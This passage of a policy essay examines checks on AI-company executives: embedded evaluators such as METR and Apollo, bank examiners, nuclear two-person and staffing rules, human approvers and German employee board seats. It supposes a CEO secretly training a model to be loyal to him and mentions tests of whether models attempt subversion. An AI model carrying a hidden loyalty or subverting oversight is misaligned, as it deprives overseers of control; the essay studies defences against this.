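In November METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its public risk report in August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, which METR had also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, called this more likely too high than too low, and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would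 have told readers more than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

No outsider could have noticed the difference between the two versions without access to the private one. But in both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low and criticised only how the company had reached or presented it. It would be a harder test of an evaluator's independence if the evaluator believed that its host should stop using a model. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR also acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been robust against a developer trying to game them.

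### What GovAI and Apollo recommend

Charnock and Williams wrote their paper with colleagues at GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, and elsewhere. They organise the design of an embedded assessment around seven questions:

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what agents can do, and model alignment |
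| How should they gather information? | With the same access as employees who do similar work, and a stated reason for any refusal |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed beforehand |
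| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with only narrow redactions |
| Where should they take serious concerns? | To a named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government |

On paper, Anthropic's October arrangement comes closer to this than OpenAI's fixed pilots. Under the recommendations, a company would also have to publish which findings it intended to act on, with a plan and regular updates, so a chief executive could not simply acknowledge the report and set it aside.

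The last recommendation is the most important if the chief executive is the problem. A senior employee responsible for safety normally answers to that executive, so evaluators would need to report directly to the board. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as alternatives. With evaluators reporting to it, either body would be much better informed than OpenAI's board was in 2023, when the board depended on two of Altman's colleagues for information.

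Some of the paper's proposals for protecting trade secrets could weaken the check. They include supervising evaluators and physically separating them from work unrelated to the assessment. A company that supervises evaluators learns what they are looking at, and an evasive executive could use this to move or disguise what they might open next. Instead, an independent body could record the evaluators' activity and release the record only if someone suspected a leak.

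Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's own safety claims and try to verify or refute each one. Apollo is following this design at OpenAI, where it is testing the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A specific claim is harder for a company to evade than a general assurance, and readers can see which claims the evaluator was unable to check. But the evaluator may never examine subjects on which the company makes no claim, such as who ordered a change in training. Apollo regards its principles as a minimum and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

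### The critics

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's programme and praises its choice of partners, since nobody was forcing the company to do anything. But he objects that evaluators with limited scopes do not have the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI mentioned the Accord in its announcement but not Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. Many safety researchers also told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

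OpenAI can reply that this is a first phase, and that a new programme may reasonably begin with narrow questions. It is giving its assessors source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and time with researchers. But it has not said when the second phase will start or what further access it will bring, which makes this defence harder to accept. In October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said that the issue was how he had communicated with METR. The dismissals may discourage employees from talking freely to evaluators.

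Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies, but free use of their models can be worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

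These ties have not stopped METR from publicly criticizing Anthropic, but they could still affect which questions it asks, and readers could not tell that from its published reviews. The ties exist partly because few people understand frontier AI, and most of those who do have worked or studied with someone at a leading company. Stricter rules on conflicts would leave fewer qualified evaluators, at least until governments or universities trained more. Having several evaluators with different funders examine the same company would partly address the problem.

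Gyges's objection about numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. In the earlier illustration, two administrators who each had a 5% chance of speaking up left a 90% chance of silence about the secret order. Adding six evaluators with the same 5% chance each would reduce it to about 66%. If each evaluator instead had a 20% chance of finding the change and reporting it, it would fall to about 24%, though evaluators who work as a team are likely to miss the same things. A small group can make a difference, but only if it spends its time on the most dangerous kinds of change. Its AI tools could widen the search, provided they do not come from the company it is examining.

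Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A regulator's oversight is compulsory, whereas evaluators know that a company can ask them to leave if they cause trouble. Supporters can answer that expelling METR would be public, and would alarm customers, employees and legislators more than a missing quarterly summary would. That risk should restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but a chief executive who was about to gain far more from a secretly loyal model might accept the bad publicity.

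### Bank examiners and the London Whale

Amodei's comparison with banking suggests that embedded supervision has already worked in another industry, but it has sometimes failed there. The best-documented failure was at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, where about 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, worked on site. In 2012 the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that these examiners had barely looked at.

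The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits. They built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. In 2013, the Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron published a report on the case, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

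The portfolio had existed for more than five years when the press revealed the trades in April 2012, but the bank had told the OCC almost nothing about it. In January the bank told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, then tripled it in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. During the same period, the bank's standard reports omitted performance data for the office that made the trades, and the OCC did not notice until April. The New York Times reported that regulators had stationed no examiners in that office.

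The OCC also failed to pursue what the bank did disclose. The investment office broke its risk limits or set off warnings more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's routine reports showed breaches that had lasted for weeks, but the examiners did not ask about them. When the press reported the trades, the OCC demanded an explanation and received reassurances and very little data. It considered the matter closed by the end of April. It learned of the scale of the losses only a few days before the bank announced them in May.

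An AI developer could deceive six evaluators in the same ways. They might sit with the safety team while the important work happened elsewhere, and they could easily fail to notice that a report had stopped arriving. Evaluators should therefore keep their own list of the records they expect, investigate when one is missing, and check the company's list of models against its chip and electricity records. They also need enough time to follow up on the alerts they receive, because JPMorgan's examiners had warnings for months.

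### Powers that a contract cannot provide

The OCC's examiners failed despite having powers that no AI evaluator has. The banking statute that Charnock and colleagues cite allows an examiner to investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. The OCC can also fine a bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice and remove its executives. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators over the losses. Prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses but dropped the cases in 2017, so Gyges gives regulators too much credit in describing them as sending bankers to prison.

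Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep their findings confidential. METR can publish its disagreement with a company while the company is still using the model, and other researchers can then check METR's argument. By contrast, the public learned how the OCC had handled JPMorgan largely because a Senate subcommittee obtained the records. Under a purely governmental system, a weak examiner's mistakes might stay hidden for years.

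Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring large developers to host evaluators who report to both the public and a regulator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but each company will choose its own auditor. A stronger law would let the regulator assign evaluators from an approved list, bar the company from dismissing them, and send disputes over redactions to a judge who could read the original. The evaluators could continue to publish, and officials could compel the company to produce evidence it had refused to show the evaluators.

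Such a law would matter most if a chief executive told the evaluators to leave. Under the present arrangements, METR would have to leave and could do nothing more than tell the public. A bank's chief executive who locked out the OCC would be breaking the law. The agency could seek a court order to get back in, and could also start proceedings to remove the executive.

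## Minimum human staffing: nuclear control rooms and the two-person rule

Employees can restrain a company because it needs their help to carry out a dangerous order, whereas an embedded evaluator can report the order but can't stop it by refusing to help. Lawmakers could preserve part of that dependence on employees by requiring highly automated AI developers to employ a minimum number of qualified people and get their approval for certain operations. American law already requires licensed people at the controls of nuclear reactors, and the US military doesn't let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon.

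### Who must be in a nuclear control room

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required only one operator at the controls and one senior operator on site or on call. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) traces the present staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), to the studies that followed the accident. The NRC published that rule in 1983.

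The minimum for each shift depends on the number of reactors and control rooms. A site with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. If two running reactors share a control room, the site needs one more operator. A senior operator must stay in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed person must be at the controls of each fuelled reactor. A senior operator must directly supervise any change to the reactor's core and may have no other duties at the same time.

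The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* also bars unlicensed people from operating the controls. Anyone who adjusts other equipment that could affect the reactor's power must do so with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. So a plant manager without a licence can order a power increase but can't lawfully carry it out alone.

The licence belongs to the operator, who must pass NRC examinations and a medical check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep it active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. The NRC can also act against an operator personally, so an operator who obeys an unlawful order risks their career. The company can still dismiss operators, but it must tell the NRC within 30 days under the Code of Federal Regulations'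 *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*.

Companies sometimes break even these simple rules by accident. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes a 1993 incident at the Byron plant, when the only senior operator in the control room left to look at an equipment problem. The remaining operators didn't notice for about 22 minutes, until somebody called and asked for a senior colleague.

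### How automation reduced the numbers

NuScale Power designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. The 1983 rule would have required up to 12 licensed people at the controls, and its staffing table didn't cover more than two reactors per control room. In 2015, NuScale proposed six people. The NRC accepted the proposal and wrote it into its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), so companies that build the certified design don't need an exemption.

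NuScale had meanwhile asked to use only three people, without the separate engineering adviser that the NRC had introduced after Three Mile Island. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation of this request. Crews of three worked through three simulated emergencies, including damage to a reactor core and a fault that affected every reactor at once. Only 3 of the 20 events had come up in their training. The crews completed every task except an administrative one with no deadline, which they put aside for something more urgent.

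The NRC approved the smaller crew in May 2021, on conditions. The plant's safety analysis could not rely on operators to control any of the accidents the design had to withstand. In more extreme accidents, operators could have only two important tasks, both simple enough for one person to do from the control room. NRC staff called this a "first-of-a-kind approach to control room staffing".

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). A company can now propose its own staffing numbers if it supports them with an analysis of what its operators have to do. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must follow it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility licensee requirements*). Plants whose safety does not depend on human action can use "generally licensed" operators, who don't need individual licences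 (Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*). But even at those plants, somebody must monitor the reactors continually and be able to start a shutdown immediately (Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*).

An AI developer's minimum staffing should depend on the number of sensitive decisions, because the developer needs people who will see a dangerous order and can refuse it, however little other work there is for them. The NRC was asking whether three people could keep the reactors safe, not whether they could restrain the plant's owner. If AI systems trained models and fixed faults without help, a developer could use the NRC's reasoning to argue for a minimum of zero, because a workload analysis would show no work for people to do.

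### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The two-person rule is a closer model because it is meant to restrain people. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes the aim of preventing a "lone individual" from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to *Two-man rule*, also from The President and the Bomb.

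The second person has to understand the work. Under a 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, both people had to be certified as reliable, trained in safety, designated for the task, and able to detect a wrong act promptly. Crews had to report a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nobody had touched it. By that standard, an AI developer would break the rule if one executive had sole control of the training data, whether or not he had changed it.

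The two-person rule guards against a rogue technician or officer, not against the president. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) calls for safeguards against deliberate launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". The president can give that order without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

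At an AI company, a two-person rule would make it harder for one engineer to steal a model, but the chief executive could still tell two engineers to alter it. To restrain the chief executive, the rule would have to cover the chief executive's orders, and at least one of the two people approving them would have to be someone the chief executive could not choose or dismiss.

### Europe's review of flying with one pilot

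Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study that included a large survey and two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated".

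One difficulty was noticing when the lone pilot fell ill. A simulation study had suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average, and the available sensors were less accurate than a colleague. A pilot who has just woken may also be impaired for up to 35 minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace the way two pilots check each other's work. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the solo periods in the study lasted up to 150 minutes and healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between breaks.

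EASA concluded only that the safety of solo flying had not been sufficiently demonstrated. The study did not show that solo flying must be dangerous, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems that would support a lone pilot. EASA wants airlines to gain experience with the new cockpit technology while two pilots are still flying. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* that US regulators ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain business jets.

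Lawmakers could put the same burden of proof on AI developers. A company that wanted to replace its human approvers with AI would first run both side by side and show that the AI refused at least as many bad requests. Someone outside the company would have to run the trial and include improper requests from the chief executive.

### Which operations would need a person's approval

Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal for a legal minimum of human staff at AI developers, but parts of the idea exist. In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control for AI developers, under which an engineer needs a colleague's agreement to get temporary access to critical systems. In 2025 it said that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. With some exceptions, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately check a match from certain facial-recognition systems before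 anyone acts on it. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that would show how much human checking remained, but would not set a minimum.

A law could start with five kinds of operation:

| Operation | The danger | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a model's training goals | A hidden loyalty | The new data or scoring rules, compared with the old ones |
| Exporting model weights | A copy beyond the company's controls | The recipient, destination and purpose |
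| Switching off monitoring | Nobody sees what happens next | Which alerts will stop, for how long, and what replaces them |
| Running a model without its usual restrictions | A model that follows harmful orders | The user, the task and the time limit |
| Granting a large amount of unlogged compute | A shadow deployment | The number of chips, the job and the reason for not logging it |

The rule on training goals should apply to the chief executive's secret change in the running example, but he could avoid it by describing the new data as a routine correction. The law should therefore cover every change to the data or scoring rules that shape a model's behaviour, whatever reason the company gives. The software discussed earlier, which blocks unlogged actions, could also block unapproved ones.

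Two people should approve each operation, and neither should be the one who requested it. Both need to understand training data and code well enough to recognise a disguised change. A regulator could examine them on the company's own systems and require regular practical work, as the NRC does for reactor operators. Otherwise their knowledge would soon be out of date at a company where AI does nearly everything.

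At least one of the two approvers should not depend on the chief executive for their job or pay. A regulator or an independent board committee could appoint that person, who should hold no shares in the company. Both approvers should have at least ten minutes for each decision, with the right to take longer and demand more evidence. If they do not answer, the operation should not go ahead.

Protection from dismissal needs to be stronger than in the nuclear industry, where a company has up to 30 days after a dismissal to tell the NRC. An AI developer should have to give notice before it removes an approver, and sensitive operations should stop whenever it has too few approvers. An executive then couldn't get an operation approved just by dismissing the person who had refused it. NuScale's plan lets a crew fall below its minimum for up to two hours if somebody is unexpectedly absent, because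 a running reactor can't be left alone, but a training run can usually wait. The approvers would also need legal protection from other kinds of retaliation.

### How many approvers a company would need

The number of people depends mainly on how many requests reach them. If each decision takes ten minutes and each person reviews requests for eight hours a day, the totals are:

| Requests a day | Hours of work | People needed | If two people check each request |
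|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33 | about 4 | about 8 |
| 20,000 | 3,333 | about 417 | about 833 |

These estimates are low because they leave out breaks, holidays, night shifts and difficult cases. A company with four employees and 20,000 requests a day could spend only about six seconds on each request.

Recruiting 417 approvers would be harder than paying them. At $500,000 a year each, they would cost about $210 million, or about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but they would all have to understand the work and agree to spend every day reading requests.

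Small changes in the definition of a sensitive operation would greatly change how many approvers the company needs. If one in 10,000 of the 864 million daily actions in the earlier logging example needed approval, the company would need 1,800 people to handle the 86,400 daily requests, even if only one person checked each request. If one in a million needed approval, 18 people would be enough.

### How human approval becomes a formality

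When American mortgage companies had too many documents to sign, the legal requirement for a person's signature no longer ensured that anyone had checked them. In many states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home has to give the court a sworn statement from someone who has checked the records. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours, and did not check the details. At DocX, which prepared mortgage paperwork, several people signed as Linda Green, a real employee whose short name was convenient to sign.

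The practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Robo-signing continued for years because the paperwork looked correct. A regulator that only counted signatures at an AI developer would miss the same problem.

More time might not be enough, because people tend to trust computers too much. This automation bias can lead them to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some students an automated aid for a simulated flying task. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. In a follow-up experiment,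 pairs were as likely as individuals to miss such events, so a second approver may help less than hoped.

Experts are vulnerable to automation bias too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group was right 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

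The computer errors in these experiments were not designed to mislead. At a highly automated AI developer, AI agents would probably write the explanation for each request, and a chief executive trying to evade the check could have the agents make it as persuasive as possible. Approvers should therefore see the change itself before they read any summary.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty systems look legitimate and shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the errors. A chief executive could similarly present two signatures as proof that a change to a model was proper.

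Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it before the public reviews the plan. NuScale's simulator tests provided this kind of evidence. An AI developer could hide faults in realistic training changes and measure how many its approvers found. If they missed most of the faults, the law should not treat their approval as a safeguard.

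### Keeping approvers alert and independent

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. A company could automate routine approvals and reserve human attention for the five kinds of operation in the table. But if almost every request is proper, approvers may stop expecting a bad one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

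Test cases can counter this. Software at airports inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to check that screeners are paying attention. Each day, a regulator could likewise plant two improper requests among an AI developer's 200. An approver who accepted everything would fail on the first day, and one who caught half of the planted requests would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of catching ten in a row. The company must not know which requests are tests, or somebody could warn the approvers.

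Tests are better at measuring an approver's attention than their willingness to refuse a powerful person. An approver might reject a suspicious request from an unknown engineer but accept the same request from the chief executive, so some of the tests should appear to come from the chief executive. This would also make it easier to refuse his real requests, since the approver could say that the request had looked like a test.

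A chief executive could also fill the posts with loyal people who pass every test and still approve his secret order. An outsider is less likely to approve it but may know too little about the company to spot a disguised change. Pairing an outsider with an experienced employee would help with both problems, unless the outsider deferred to the employee. To reduce that risk, the two should record their decisions separately before discussing them.

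An evasive executive might also avoid the approvers by splitting a change into small pieces or labelling it as something that did not need their consent. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the approvals with the logged changes to training data. A defiant executive could dismiss all the approvers. This would halt his own sensitive work if a cloud provider's systems still required their consent, but if only the law required it, he could continue until a court or regulator made him stop.

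## Employee board seats: German codetermination

A human approver can block a single operation, but the board has the power to dismiss the chief executive who ordered it. Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some of a company's directors. Germany has one of the strongest versions, and economists have studied it closely. Employee directors there rarely control a company, and those at Volkswagen held half the seats but did not expose the emissions fraud. The rules also depend on how many people a company employs, and automation would reduce that number.

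### How the German system works

Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the company day to day. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, monitors them and can dismiss them, and it often has to approve large investments. Employees elect members only to the supervisory board.

Their share of the seats depends on the size of the workforce. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) covers medium-sized companies, and the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) covers the largest:

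| Usual number of employees | Employees' share of the supervisory board | Who wins if the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | None, except at some older companies | Shareholders |
| 501 to 2,000 | One third | Shareholders, who have a majority |
| More than 2,000 | Half | The chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side |

A company with more than 20,000 employees has a 20-member board. Seven of the ten employee seats go to the company's own staff, one of whom must be a senior manager, and three go to trade union representatives.

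The board needs a two-thirds majority to elect its chair. If it can't reach one, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose the vice-chair. When a vote is tied twice, the chair casts the deciding vote, so a united shareholder side always wins.

Appointing or dismissing an executive also requires two-thirds of the board in the first vote. If that vote fails, a committee with equal numbers from both sides has a month to make a proposal, which then needs a simple majority. The chair can use a casting vote only after this second vote. On a 20-member board, the employee side could therefore dismiss a chief executive if it voted together and won over one shareholder representative.

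Employee directors have the same rights and duties as other directors, set mostly by the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965). Executives must report regularly to the supervisory board on the company's plans, finances and important transactions. Any member can demand a further report, which goes to the whole board. The board can also inspect the company's records or hire an expert to inspect them, but a single member can't order an inspection. Members must keep confidential information to themselves. An employee director who learned of a suspicious training run could question the executives about it, but could not normally tell the colleagues who had voted for them.

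The company must not obstruct employee directors' work on the board or hold back their careers because of it. At the largest companies, removing employee directors before their term ends takes three-quarters of the votes cast by the employees or their delegates, and the chief executive has no say. But an employee director who stops working for the company loses the seat.

### The reform of 1994

Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, no matter how few people they employed, unless one family owned the whole company. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house of parliament, wanted to keep it. Under a last-minute compromise, existing companies of that size kept their employee directors, while those registered from 10 August 1994 did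 not need any.

In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used the cutoff date to compare otherwise similar companies. A company registered in July 1994 had to keep its employee directors permanently, while one registered that September had none unless it grew past 500 employees. The main comparison covered companies founded within two years of the cutoff. Founders had only weeks to react to the compromise, and the economists found no sign that founders had delayed registration to escape the rule. As a further check, they looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, which the reform did not affect.

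Employee directors made little difference to wages. Estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3% higher pay, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. Employees did not receive a larger share of what their companies produced either. Companies with employee directors had, if anything, more buildings and equipment. This contradicts a well-known prediction Michael Jensen and William Meckling made in 1979, that workers would consume their company's assets and scare investors away.

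Shareholders still held two-thirds of the seats, and most votes on German supervisory boards are reportedly unanimous. This unanimity is hard to interpret, because executives may drop plans that employee directors would oppose, or the employee directors may go along with the majority.

The study is only indirect evidence about AI developers. Few of the companies had more than 500 employees. The economists did not measure fraud, and they left out scientific research companies because the law exempts them.

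### Little influence over strategy

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021), a wider review, found small or no effects across Europe. In a Finnish survey, about 30% of employee directors thought they could improve working conditions, 15% thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategy. Representatives in several countries said managers made strategic decisions out of their sight and presented them afterwards.

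The review gives three reasons for these small effects: the laws give employees little formal power, European workers already have considerable informal influence, and unions and labour law deal with many of the same problems. The second and third reasons apply less in the United States, so employee directors might matter more there. But *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) points to similar results from large French companies after 2015, even though French labour relations are much more hostile than German ones.

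This evidence answers the objection that employee directors would ruin a company. It gives less reason to expect them to stop a determined chief executive, because he would not tell them if he had a model altered to secretly favour him.

A comparison of listed German companies slightly above and below the 500-employee threshold between 2009 and 2015 offers some evidence on how well employee directors detect misconduct. Companies with employee directors made fewer extreme accounting adjustments. The directors also seemed to resist cuts to administrative spending that made profits look better but threatened jobs. They did not restrain overproduction, which gives employees more work and also makes profits look better by spreading fixed costs over more units. Employee directors appear to have been good monitors as long as their colleagues' pay did not suffer.

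The law professor Katja Langenbucher finds that companies with employee directors do better on accounting and disclosure, but warns that the cause is hard to establish.

### Why Volkswagen's employee directors did not expose the fraud

Volkswagen's employee directors were among the most powerful in Germany. They held 10 of the 20 board seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, which wanted to protect local jobs, appointed two more directors, giving the two groups a majority. The employee directors could also block the building or relocation of a factory, because a special law required two-thirds of the board to approve it.

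They used this power a few months before the fraud became public. In April 2015 the board's chair, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The head of Volkswagen's works council, which represents employees in the workplace, backed Winterkorn, as did the premier of Lower Saxony and some of Piëch's own relatives. Piëch had to resign instead, and employees had helped to save a chief executive, as they also did at OpenAI in 2023.

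Berthold Huber, the vice-chair and a former head of the IG Metall trade union, then led the board temporarily until October, according to WSWS (2019), a socialist news site hostile to the union. An employee-side member therefore led the board during the last months of the deception, although a vice-chair has no casting vote.

*The Bug at Volkswagen* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), by Charles Elson and two co-authors, attributes Volkswagen's diesel fraud to the board members' shared interest in growth. Piëch wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, employees wanted jobs, and Lower Saxony wanted employment for its voters. The Porsche and Piëch families owned 31.5% of the company but controlled 50.7% of the votes, so outside investors had little power to object. The fraud benefited none of these groups in the end, but they had no strong reason to ask how the company had managed to sell so many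 diesel cars.

Elson and his co-authors also argue that codetermination can reduce the information a board receives. Shareholders' representatives often prefer to settle matters privately with management, and the full board gets its papers late or meets less often. Employee directors might then vote on decisions that others had already made. The Systemic Justice Project's *Lie of Emission* reports that Volkswagen's American chief told Congress no board meeting had approved the software. He had a strong reason to protect the board, but his account is consistent with the engineers' objections, which went to managers in their own department.

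The employee side was not always independent of management either. Board Agenda (2016) mentions an earlier scandal in which Volkswagen secretly paid bonuses to keep union members happy.

Elson and his co-authors think part of the trouble is that employee directors have to supervise their own and their colleagues' managers. Bodie (2019), in *Worker Participation, Sustainability, and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that managers and labour leaders were too close, but notes that Volkswagen's management below the board was still a traditional hierarchy, and argues for giving workers power at every level. Bodie's remedy fits the facts of the case better, because the engineers who called the software cheating needed someone to take their objection to, and the ten employee representatives on the board were too distant to help.

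The Volkswagen case does not prove that employee directors make fraud more likely, since Enron's board failed without any. Langenbucher points out that Wirecard had none either, because it had managed to avoid codetermination. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer found no sign that companies generally keep their workforces small to escape the rules, but accept that a determined company often could. Even if most companies are honest enough not to avoid the rules, those that most need oversight still might.

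### Fewer employees, fewer seats

No AI company would have to break the German rules to escape them. Suppose a developer grows richer as it automates:

| Stage | Employees | Yearly revenue | Employee seats under the German thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4,000 | $20 billion | Half |
| Partly automated | 1,500 | $50 billion | One third |
| Highly automated | 300 | $200 billion | None |

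Employees would lose their last seats just as the company became most powerful. They might keep some if the developer belonged to a larger group, because the German law for the largest companies counts the staff of subsidiaries towards the parent company's total. If Google's parent company were German, for instance, Google DeepMind's employees could vote for the parent's directors. But most of the other voters would not work in AI research.

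A chief executive could also target individual employee directors. German law forbids him to punish them for their work on the board, but at a highly automated developer he could often say truthfully that an AI system now did a director's regular job. Dismissal on that ground would end the director's term, and a substitute would take over.

The remaining employees might not want to challenge him. Volkswagen's employee directors cared about jobs, and staff at an AI developer may care at least as much about their shares. Someone with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million if a scandal cut the price by a fifth. OpenAI's staff had a similar reason to support Altman in 2023. Job guarantees would also be cheap, since paying 300 people $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, or about 0.6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2026.

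Even a brave employee director at a highly automated AI developer would know less than one at a carmaker, because their colleagues would notice little that they could pass on.

### Repairing the German model

Lawmakers could replace the headcount threshold with one based on revenue or computing power, both of which California's SB 53 already uses. Cutting revenue to stay below a threshold would hurt a company more than cutting staff. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that exceed both thresholds, which could exempt a developer that has little revenue and is funded by investors. Employees should have board seats if their company exceeds either threshold.

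The seats would also have to survive layoffs, and Germany has precedents. Stock corporations registered before August 1994 keep their employee directors even if they have fewer than 500 employees, unless a single family owns them. Registering again as a new stock corporation doesn't remove the requirement. Shareholders challenged the rule, but Germany's constitutional court upheld it in 2014. In the steel industry, employees' rights can follow the business into an affiliated company after a merger or transfer, according to the law reproduced by worker-participation.eu (2024). An equivalent rule for AI would preserve the seats as long as a company trained or ran frontier models, and extend them to any affiliate that took over its models or chips. Employee directors should serve out a fixed term, on full pay, even if the company abolished their jobs.

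Permanent seats achieve little if the chief executive can choose the voters. In a company of 300 people, 151 votes would be a majority, and he could get many of them by hiring loyal staff. To make this harder, former employees could keep their votes for, say, five years after leaving. If the imaginary developer in the table shrank to 300 employees within five years, up to 3,700 former employees could also vote, and he would need about 2,000 votes, many of them from people he had laid off.

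Former employees have their own drawbacks as voters. Some would work for competitors, many would still own shares, and their knowledge of the company would soon be outdated. Excluding those who work for competitors would solve only the first problem. Five years after the last large layoff, the electorate would also shrink back to roughly the current staff.

Some seats could go to people from outside the company, as union seats can in Germany. Lawmakers might let engineers' professional bodies or the technicians at the developer's cloud provider fill them. Governments could also appoint directors, but Lower Saxony's directors show that a government may care more about local jobs than about compliance. An elected official might also hesitate to embarrass a developer that paid a large share of the state's taxes.

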